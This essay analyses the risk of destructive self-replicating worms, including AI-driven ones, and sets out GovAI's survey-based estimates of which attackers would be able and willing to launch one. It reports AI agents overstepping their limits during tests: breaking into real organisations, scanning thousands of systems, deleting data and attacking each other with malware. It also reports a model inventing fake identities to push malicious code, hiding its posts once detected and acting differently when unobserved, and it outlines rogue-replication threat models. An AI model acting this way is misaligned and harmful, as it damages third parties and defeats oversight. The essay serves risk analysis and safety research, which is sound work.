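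A more mundane explanation is that the model was carrying out its task in a way its operators would not have wanted. Its orders were to keep the system running, and a second copy does that. The file also gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the upgrade, which exposed the model to the idea. This explanation doesn't require the model to have valued its own survival. Pan and colleagues describe only one such trial, so it can't show how often a model would do this.

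Newer models are also generally willing to help when someone asks. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), researchers asked AI models to write a self-replicating program. Five of nine leading models and two smaller open-weight ones wrote programs that copied themselves and whose copies did the same. None of the 18 small models run on the researchers' own hardware succeeded. Only one request was refused, by a filter that the model's provider had put in front of it. These results matter because attackers will certainly ask for such programs, but they are not evidence that a model would write one unasked.

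### Agents that sabotaged each other

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives better evidence about ordinary agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate machines and told each to translate a shared piece of software into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed, and the researchers left them alone for four hours.

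Every model tested concluded that the other agents were blocking its work on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept finding and killing their rivals' processes. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's legitimate work. They also used self-replicating malware against each other, though nobody had told them to attack anything.

The malware that the agents wrote replicated, but Claude itself did not. Even so, this is close to the case of an agent that spreads itself to complete its task. The job was translating code, and self-copying software became useful only because something kept undoing the work. The researchers set up the conflict deliberately, but according to SecurityWeek they were imitating behaviour that Anthropic had already seen in real use. Companies increasingly run several agents on the same systems, so contradictory instructions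 like these will not be rare.

Many of the conflicts ended well. Some agents realized their instructions were incompatible, stopped fighting, recorded their actions and asked for human help. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often won by force or left the conflict unresolved. But Anthropic's most advanced models often locked their rivals out before making peace. With a real worm, an agent that reverses course after the first hour may be too late to stop the copies.

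### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The agents in that study could harm only each other. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

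In each test, Anthropic told Claude to find a hidden piece of information on another machine and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic had also wrongly told the models that they were offline, but that only partly explains their behavior, because they went to great lengths to finish the task.

Mythos 5 is the clearest example. It tried to publish malicious code in a public software library. For this it needed an account with an email address, and getting an email address seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, all of which failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one.

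Theorists of AI risk have long predicted this pattern, which they call instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal is, money, access and computing power will often help it reach that goal. Mythos 5 needed money only to pay for the phone number. A system could likewise look for extra machines because they would help with its task, without any wish to survive.

The code was online for about an hour before the library's security system removed it. Mythos 5 got into a security company's systems using login details stolen from one of the computers that had run the code. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the code went on to copy itself, as Shai-Hulud did.

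The other models also went well outside their targets. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 systems when it couldn't reach the one it was looking for. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations after failing to abort its task.

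The scan of 9,000 systems may be the most relevant of these facts for someone thinking of releasing an AI worm. If a worm sent to disable one railway couldn't get into the railway's network, it might start trying other organizations' networks, departing from its owner's orders even though it had no aim of its own.

No Claude model copied itself out of a test or deliberately tried to escape. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the tests ran on computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so Claude probably couldn't have copied its weights if it had tried. These models didn't need to copy themselves to do serious damage, but we don't know what they would have done if copying had been possible and useful.

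### How far to trust the models' explanations

Anthropic said in July that it had seen no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it reached the same conclusion in its September assessment. To check for further cases, it searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, is also investigating, with wide access to records and staff. This matters because a company has an interest in finding that its product has no hidden aims.

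The September assessment was less reassuring about the reasons the models gave. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was conclusive. It sometimes noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or not. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

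This last finding bears on whether detection could deter an AI system. If a model behaves differently when watched, supervision may improve its behaviour, but perhaps only where supervisors can see it. More encouragingly, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearly stating what is off limits does restrain some models.

### Fake identities in the British test

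In late July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people. AISI had told them to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't previously been clear that a model with safety training needed that instruction.

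One agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

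When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. This is a small example of an AI system reacting to detection by hiding. In the four incidents at Anthropic, by contrast, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done.

The agent didn't spread, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. But the code could have reached the project's users if the maintainer had accepted it, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

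Later agents did, however, reuse the accounts that an earlier one had left online. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson counts this among the recent cases of AI agents coordinating, and argues that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. The agents in this case benefited from each other's work without anyone arranging it, though AISI's account suggests something looser than a conspiracy, since they worked separately on the same challenge. Shutting one down did not remove what it had left behind. A population of AI worms could build up shared resources in the same way.

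AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

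Newer Claude models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may be more aware of being in a test. Simulated tests can't easily settle this. In Anthropic's own September tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

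### Do the tests invite the behaviour?

Simon Willison called AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", arguing that an institute that gives hacking agents open internet access and turns off the filters should expect them to attack real targets. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, and says a mistake in some of the prompts led agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution.

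But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. An instruction to hack a simulated network also doesn't explain why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests, so its staff evidently didn't consider the outcome an acceptable consequence of testing.

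The objection is strongest against using these incidents to predict what an ordinary agent will do for an ordinary customer. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The objection applies less to the study of conflicting agents, because nobody told those agents to hack.

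The objection that the test invited the behaviour has hardly any force for an AI worm, because an attacker would create roughly the same conditions as AISI did. The attacker would tell the worm to break into systems, give it internet access, remove its safeguards and probably describe its targets loosely. AISI ended its run within an hour of an alarm, but an attacker couldn't stop a worm that quickly.

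The tests provide little evidence for or against the possibility of a misaligned AI that wants to survive. The models ignored limits to finish tasks that people had given them, which isn't evidence of a drive to escape those limits. Nobody has shown that any of them had a lasting aim of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence that alignment has failed, even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation. That is sensible, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation does the same damage as one that doesn't care about causing harm.

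Meta has also disclosed that a testing error gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together several different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin said that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases. In the same article, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defended AISI's experiment as good science. Both can be right, because realistic tests are useful and should be monitored.

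### Rogue replication

The most worrying possibility is a population of AI systems that nobody can control or shut down. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how this might arise. Pan and colleagues quote its central argument that a misaligned AI can do only limited harm while people can easily catch it and turn it off. That limit may disappear if the AI can copy itself onto machines elsewhere. In METR's scenario, such agents make money through online fraud, use it to buy computing power and hide in many separate places. They would need banks, chip sellers and the internet to keep working, so a destructive worm would damage systems they depend on.

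The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Pan and colleagues also quote, wants to forbid any attempt at self-replication because he thinks an attempt shows unacceptable intent. A ban would be easy to understand and fairly easy to check. But the upgrade experiment casts doubt on his reasoning about intent. A model that copies itself because it was told to keep a system running has a different fault from one that is trying to escape, and developers would have to fix the two differently.

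Whether a rogue population could sustain itself depends partly on whether the model is open-weight or closed. An open-weight model already runs without its developer, but a closed one could become independent only if someone stole or leaked its weights, or if it took them itself.

A capable misaligned AI might also do better by staying where it is. Its developer already gives it far more computing power than even two million hijacked household devices would. If it left, it would lose nearly all of that power, and defenders everywhere would try to remove it. The exception is a system that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it, which, like a government facing defeat, has little to lose.

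The copies would also have to keep pursuing the same aim for months. Mythos 5 was already noticeably less likely to obey a reminder three steps after reading it. A rogue system might lose track of its plans in the same way, or its copies might develop different aims and start to compete, as the three Claude agents did over a piece of software. That would make the copies less effective, though not necessarily easier to remove.

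Nobody has reported a self-sustaining population of this kind. Anthropic's search of 481 million records covered its own tests and training, and AISI has scanned around 40,000 past test records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Neither search could find an open-weight model running on a stranger's computers. People would probably notice a very large population from its traffic and its use of expensive chips, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that none exists, but much weaker evidence about a small one that avoids doing visible damage. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

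## How likely is it that someone is both able and willing?

No one seems to have published an estimate of the chance that an AI system will release a destructive worm of its own accord. For human attackers, the best numbers are in Halstead and Righetti's GovAI study, which separately estimates who is able to launch such a worm and who is willing to.

### How the model works

The model uses two probabilities for each threat actor level. Capability is the chance that an actor at that level could launch a destructive worm in the next year if it wanted to. Willingness is the chance that at least one actor at that level would launch one that year if it were able. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that level.

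To combine the levels, the model first works out the chance that nobody attacks. Each level stays quiet with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all five do is the product of those five numbers. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one attack:

P(attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

If only two levels posed a threat, with chances of 10% and 20%, the result would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Adding them would give 30%, because it would double-count the years in which both attacked. The last step is to multiply by the damage, so a 28% chance of a $10 billion attack is an expected loss of $2.8 billion a year. The model covers only the first major attack in a year, since that attack might inspire imitators or prompt people to improve their defences.

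The formula assumes that the levels act independently, but in 2017 they didn't. North Korea and Russia released their worms within seven weeks of each other because the same leak had given both of them the exploits. When attacks cluster like this, fewer years have any attacks, so the formula somewhat overstates the chance of at least one attack in a year.

### Estimates of willingness

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they also surveyed people who know about cybersecurity and AI ("experts") and superforecasters, who have done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The willingness figures come from the survey's second wave, which 4 experts and 13 superforecasters completed in December 2025 and January 2026.

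| Level | Authors | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2: individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3: criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4: states such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5: the most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The median of four experts' answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so one expert changing their mind could move it a long way. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study. The experts had no chance to compare their reasoning, and their answers ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%.

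All three groups think that at least one individual would very probably be willing. The historical record alone supports a lower figure. Halstead and Righetti count one destructive worm by an individual every 0.7 to 1.5 years around the turn of the century. If such worms appeared at random at that rate, about 50% to 75% of years would have had at least one. Most of those worms destroyed no data. The groups are more confident than the record alone would justify because there are so many hackers. They reason that out of a million people, somebody would do it.

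### The disagreement over organised groups

The estimates for TA3 range from 4% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti chose a low number mainly because gangs want to be paid and no gang or terrorist group is known to have released such a worm. They also scaled down from individuals. They assume that there are 10 to 100 times fewer groups than individual hackers, with the same mix of motives, which gives a yearly chance of 2% to 17%. (This works if the comparison is with professional hackers. By their own counts, hobbyists outnumber groups by at least 1,000 to one.)

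The estimates are easier to judge when converted into the chance that any one group would be willing. The survey put the number of TA3 groups at 100 to 1,000.

| Estimate for the whole level | Chance per group, if there are 100 | Chance per group, if there are 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors: 4% | 1 in 2,450 | 1 in 24,500 |
| Experts: 60% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,090 |
| Superforecasters: 90% | 1 in 44 | 1 in 435 |

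The paper's estimate of one attack every 25 years looks too low after two cases within five months: the file-deleting version of Shai-Hulud in November 2025 and TeamPCP's wiper in March 2026. It still looks too low even though neither is known to have destroyed data on a large scale and Shai-Hulud's creators may not be an organised group.

However, neither case was an attempt to wreck as many computers as possible. If the superforecasters were thinking of that kind of attempt, 90% seems far too high. The survey's definition of a destructive worm requires damage on "a large number of systems" without saying how many, so some of the disagreement may be about which worms qualify.

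### The disagreement over states

TA5 includes only about five states, so the experts' 35% implies that each has about a 1 in 12 chance of attacking every year. At that rate, about nine of the 26 years from 1998 to 2023 should have had an attack. Only 2017 did, when Russia released NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti start from this record, which gives 4% a year, and settle on a slightly lower figure. They also estimate how much the possibility of a war between two of these states adds to the risk. Forecasting platforms put the yearly chance of such a war at 0.4% to 4%. If a state at war had a 20% to 50% chance of using a worm, that would add at most 2 percentage points.

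The experts may have been counting smaller attacks. If Bad Rabbit and HermeticWizard qualify, and Russia was behind both, then Russia released destructive self-spreading software in two of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, or 22%, which is much closer to the experts' 35%. For a worm on NotPetya's scale or larger, the paper's estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 5% fit the record far better.

For TA4, the question is mostly about North Korea. WannaCry could mean that North Korea would release more worms if it had the exploits. But no state at this level released one between 1998 and 2009, when even individuals were able to. From those 12 years without a release, Halstead and Righetti conclude that the chance is at most about 8% a year. North Korea's success with targeted theft since then is a reason to put the chance lower. Accepting the experts' 57% would require a strong reason to think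 that North Korea, or another state like it, has changed.

### Who was able before the latest models?

The survey split capability into making an elite exploit and, for an attacker who already has one, doing everything else a worm needs. These estimates assume that the actor has a year to work and that AI does not improve further.

| Level | Exploit: authors | Exploit: experts | Exploit: superforecasters | Other tasks: authors | Other tasks: experts | Other tasks: superforecasters |
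|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| TA2 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| TA3 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| TA4 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| TA5 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The people most likely to be willing were therefore the least likely to be able. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya cost the NSA between $182,000 and $910,000 to develop, mostly in salaries. A hobbyist has about $1,000. They also found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024, and five more in 2025, in Google's list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used. None came from a hobbyist or an ordinary professional. Claude classified the exploits and nobody has independently checked the results, so the jump in 2025 may not be real.

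Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over the full range of each estimate. Simply multiplying the medians in these two tables gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4% on their own estimates, 26% on the superforecasters' and nearly 40% on the experts'. Almost all of the experts' total comes from states, while most of the superforecasters' is split between organised groups and actors at North Korea's level.

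The same kinds of people gave lower estimates when asked more directly. In the survey's first wave, in July and August 2025, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at about 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 5%. The higher damage threshold explains some of the gap, and the two waves had different numbers of experts. But 40% a year is hard to believe when the world had two such worms between 2009 and 2025, both in the same year.

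### What AI adds to the risk

To measure the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift. In it, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI lets 25% of TA2 professionals make elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The model is open-weight and has no safeguards.

| Measure | Group | Without further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
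|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms in 2026 | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The risk model's estimate is smaller, with AI adding roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The estimate is based on one attack costing $1 billion to $150 billion.

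Halstead and Righetti find the $10 billion and $15 billion starting points implausibly high, since past worms imply losses of about $1 billion a year. Extreme cases may be one reason. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss. Even the bottom of that range, $1 trillion, is ten times what Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case NotPetya would have cost.

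The increase of three to five times is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because a respondent who overestimates the damage from worms will overestimate it both with and without AI. But the increase is still the opinion of about 20 people, who will never be able to check whether they were right.

### One willing person in 217,000

Each hobbyist needs only a tiny chance of being willing for it to be nearly certain that at least one is. If each of N people is independently willing with probability q, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With a million hobbyists, that chance reaches 99% when q is about 1 in 217,000, which works out to an average of fewer than five willing people in the million.

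Even if the survey's guess is ten times too high and there are only 100,000 hobbyists, the figure becomes about 1 in 21,700, so the conclusion that such people are very rare doesn't depend much on the exact count. It does assume that some exist, but past worms and destructive programs like BrickerBot leave little doubt about that.

The same arithmetic shows a problem with how GovAI's model handles large groups. If AI gave TA2 professionals, whose willingness is 85%, a 25% capability, the model would multiply the two and get 21%.

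That is correct if everybody gains the capability at once. For instance, there might be a 25% chance that somebody posts a working exploit online that every professional could then use. The Shadow Brokers leak was such an event. But Elite Exploit Uplift describes a different case, in which a quarter of the professionals succeed and the rest fail.

Suppose there are 100,000 professionals, each acting independently, and a quarter of them, chosen at random, become able. An 85% chance of at least one willing person corresponds to an average of 1.9 willing people. On average, a quarter of those willing people, or about 0.47, are also able. The chance that at least one person is both is then 1 − 0.15^0.25, or about 38%, nearly twice the model's estimate.

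| Share of professionals who become able | GovAI's multiplication, 85% willingness | Independent people, 85% willingness | Independent people, 99% willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 4% | 9% | 21% |
| 25% | 21% | 38% | 68% |
| 50% | 43% | 61% | 90% |

The last column uses the superforecasters' willingness figure. In GovAI's multiplication, raising the chance that someone is willing from 85% to 99% raises the answer only from 21% to 25%. For independent people, it raises the answer from 38% to 68%, because 99% implies an average of 4.6 willing people instead of 1.9. The number of willing people is therefore important, and a survey about whether anyone would be willing doesn't measure it.

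Halstead and Righetti concede in a footnote that willingness depends on how many actors a level contains, and that it might have been better to include that number separately in the model.

The 38% could also be too high. It is based on the assumption that willing people are as likely as the average professional to become able, but skilled hackers can earn a good living legally and have more to lose. An angry person would also have to stay angry through three months of full-time work. If willing people were half as likely to become able, the estimate would fall back to 21%.

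An attacker also has to build the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti think a professional who already had an elite exploit would have only an 8% chance of doing so. If AI helped only with exploits, the 38% would fall to about 4%. They doubt AI's help would be that limited, since writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general programming ability. The Toronto and Palisade experiments, in which AI agents handled much of the work beyond the exploit, support their view.

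### What the model leaves out

The capability figures above may be too low for an AI worm, because GovAI's model leaves out worms that adapt after release. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that attackers might be able to build such a worm before they can make elite exploits.

The willingness figures could be too high or too low, because the survey didn't cover weapons that nobody can call back after release. Such a weapon should deter states more than hobbyists.

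The model also leaves out accidents like Robert Morris's, because it defines willingness as a decision to attack. As more people build such software, more of them will make mistakes, including people who would never have released it on purpose.

The survey is also out of date, because it closed in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Its median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 or 2032, and its median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both sets of dates). Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative, and nobody seems to have published newer ones.

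### How far exploit-writing has spread

Mythos was much better at writing exploits than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Halstead and Righetti describe a test on flaws in the Firefox browser in which Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Mythos also found a way to take full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim. FreeBSD runs on too few computers for that exploit to count as elite, and Halstead and Righetti knew of no Mythos exploit that met all their criteria. These results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, so we can't infer from them what an ordinary professional could do.

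At first only about 150 vetted organisations could use Mythos. GovAI's model depends on how long similar abilities take to reach everyone else, which governments now watch closely. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July on a benchmark that measures whether a model can build a complete exploit from a known flaw.

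By September there was an open-weight model with strong exploit-writing abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions work better. But the exact percentages matter little, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

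Other researchers support the main claim. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index from the research group Epoch AI, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

The cost of an exploit may have fallen even faster. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to make working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. That is a TA1 hobbyist's entire budget, and at least 180 times less than Halstead and Righetti's estimate for the NSA's exploit. But the two aren't equivalent, because Lee's exploits need the victim to click on something, so they aren't elite, and the model started from published fixes that showed where the flaws were. A worm that needs a click from every victim would spread much more slowly than WannaCry did.

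Nobody seems to have run the study that would settle whether Elite Exploit Uplift has happened, in which ordinary professionals would try for three months to make elite exploits. GLM-5.3 has made the scenario much more plausible than survey respondents thought it was. In GovAI's terms, the capability of TA2 professionals has probably risen well above the respondents' estimate of 0% to 0.5%, but it could still be far below 25%.

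The absence of a major worm so far is weak evidence that the danger is small. The US government published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Someone who started work that day and needed the full three months would not finish until mid-December.

### What faster patching would change

Patching reduces the number of people who can launch a damaging worm and the harm it does, because an exploit does less damage when fewer machines are open to it. Companies and individuals now patch faster than they used to. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days to install a fix. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software now install one within two weeks to three months. Patching can be faster still in an emergency. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of the servers within ten days.

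Even patching 90% of vulnerable computers may not be enough for the most widespread flaws. About 400 million computers were open to the exploit behind WannaCry before Microsoft released its fix. If 90% of them had been patched, 40 million would have remained, four times the ten million that GovAI requires for an elite exploit. Getting down to ten million would have required patching 97.5%. Patching 90% would still slow a worm, since each copy would have to try ten times as many machines to find the same number of victims.

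Attackers have sped up more than defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had recently disclosed, and according to Halstead and Righetti it produced basic exploits for 18 of them. The first was ready 31 minutes after the fix was released. An attacker with such a model could do most of the work and still have weeks in which millions of machines are unpatched.

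Lee's experiment shows a gap that only Firefox's developers can shorten. They add fixes to the public source code before they send users the update, so an attacker can study a fix before anyone can install it. The developers could shorten the gap by releasing updates sooner or by keeping fixes private until the update is out.

A rush of newly discovered flaws also makes patching harder. In October 2026, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that emergency responders were under strain but sees this as the system working, with more people joining to help fix the flaws. Lambert also expects the number of flaws to take a long time to level off. Halstead and Righetti expect a similar pattern, with more danger in the first weeks and months after a new model appears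 and possibly less after 6 to 12 months, once developers have used AI to check new software before selling it.

Patching would do less against an AI worm, which doesn't depend on a single flaw.

### What restricting access would change

The survey also asked how much it would help to keep such models away from attackers. One option was to keep them closed permanently, with safeguards against misuse. The other was to give four large software companies and three groups of vetted security researchers access four months before an open-weight release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either option would reduce the risk compared with an immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

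They expected safeguards to work best against hobbyists and lone professionals. More capable attackers could get around them, or steal the model and sell exploits to everyone else. This is encouraging because individuals are the most likely to be willing. Restrictions help most before the ability becomes common. On the independent calculation, cutting the share of able professionals from 25% to 5% would lower the chance that someone is both able and willing from 38% to 9%, while cutting the share from 100% to 50% would lower that chance only from 85% to 61%.

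One company can't maintain limits on access by itself. Anthropic kept Mythos closed, and its partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Mythos was announced, attackers could download GLM-5.3. The world got roughly the head start described in the survey, except that a competitor ended it. Several respondents had thought four months would be too short to fix everything that mattered.

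Closed models have since moved further ahead. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. The network had no deliberately planted way in. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by about mid-2027. Governments could delay that date only by persuading developers in several countries, including China, to hold back their most capable models.
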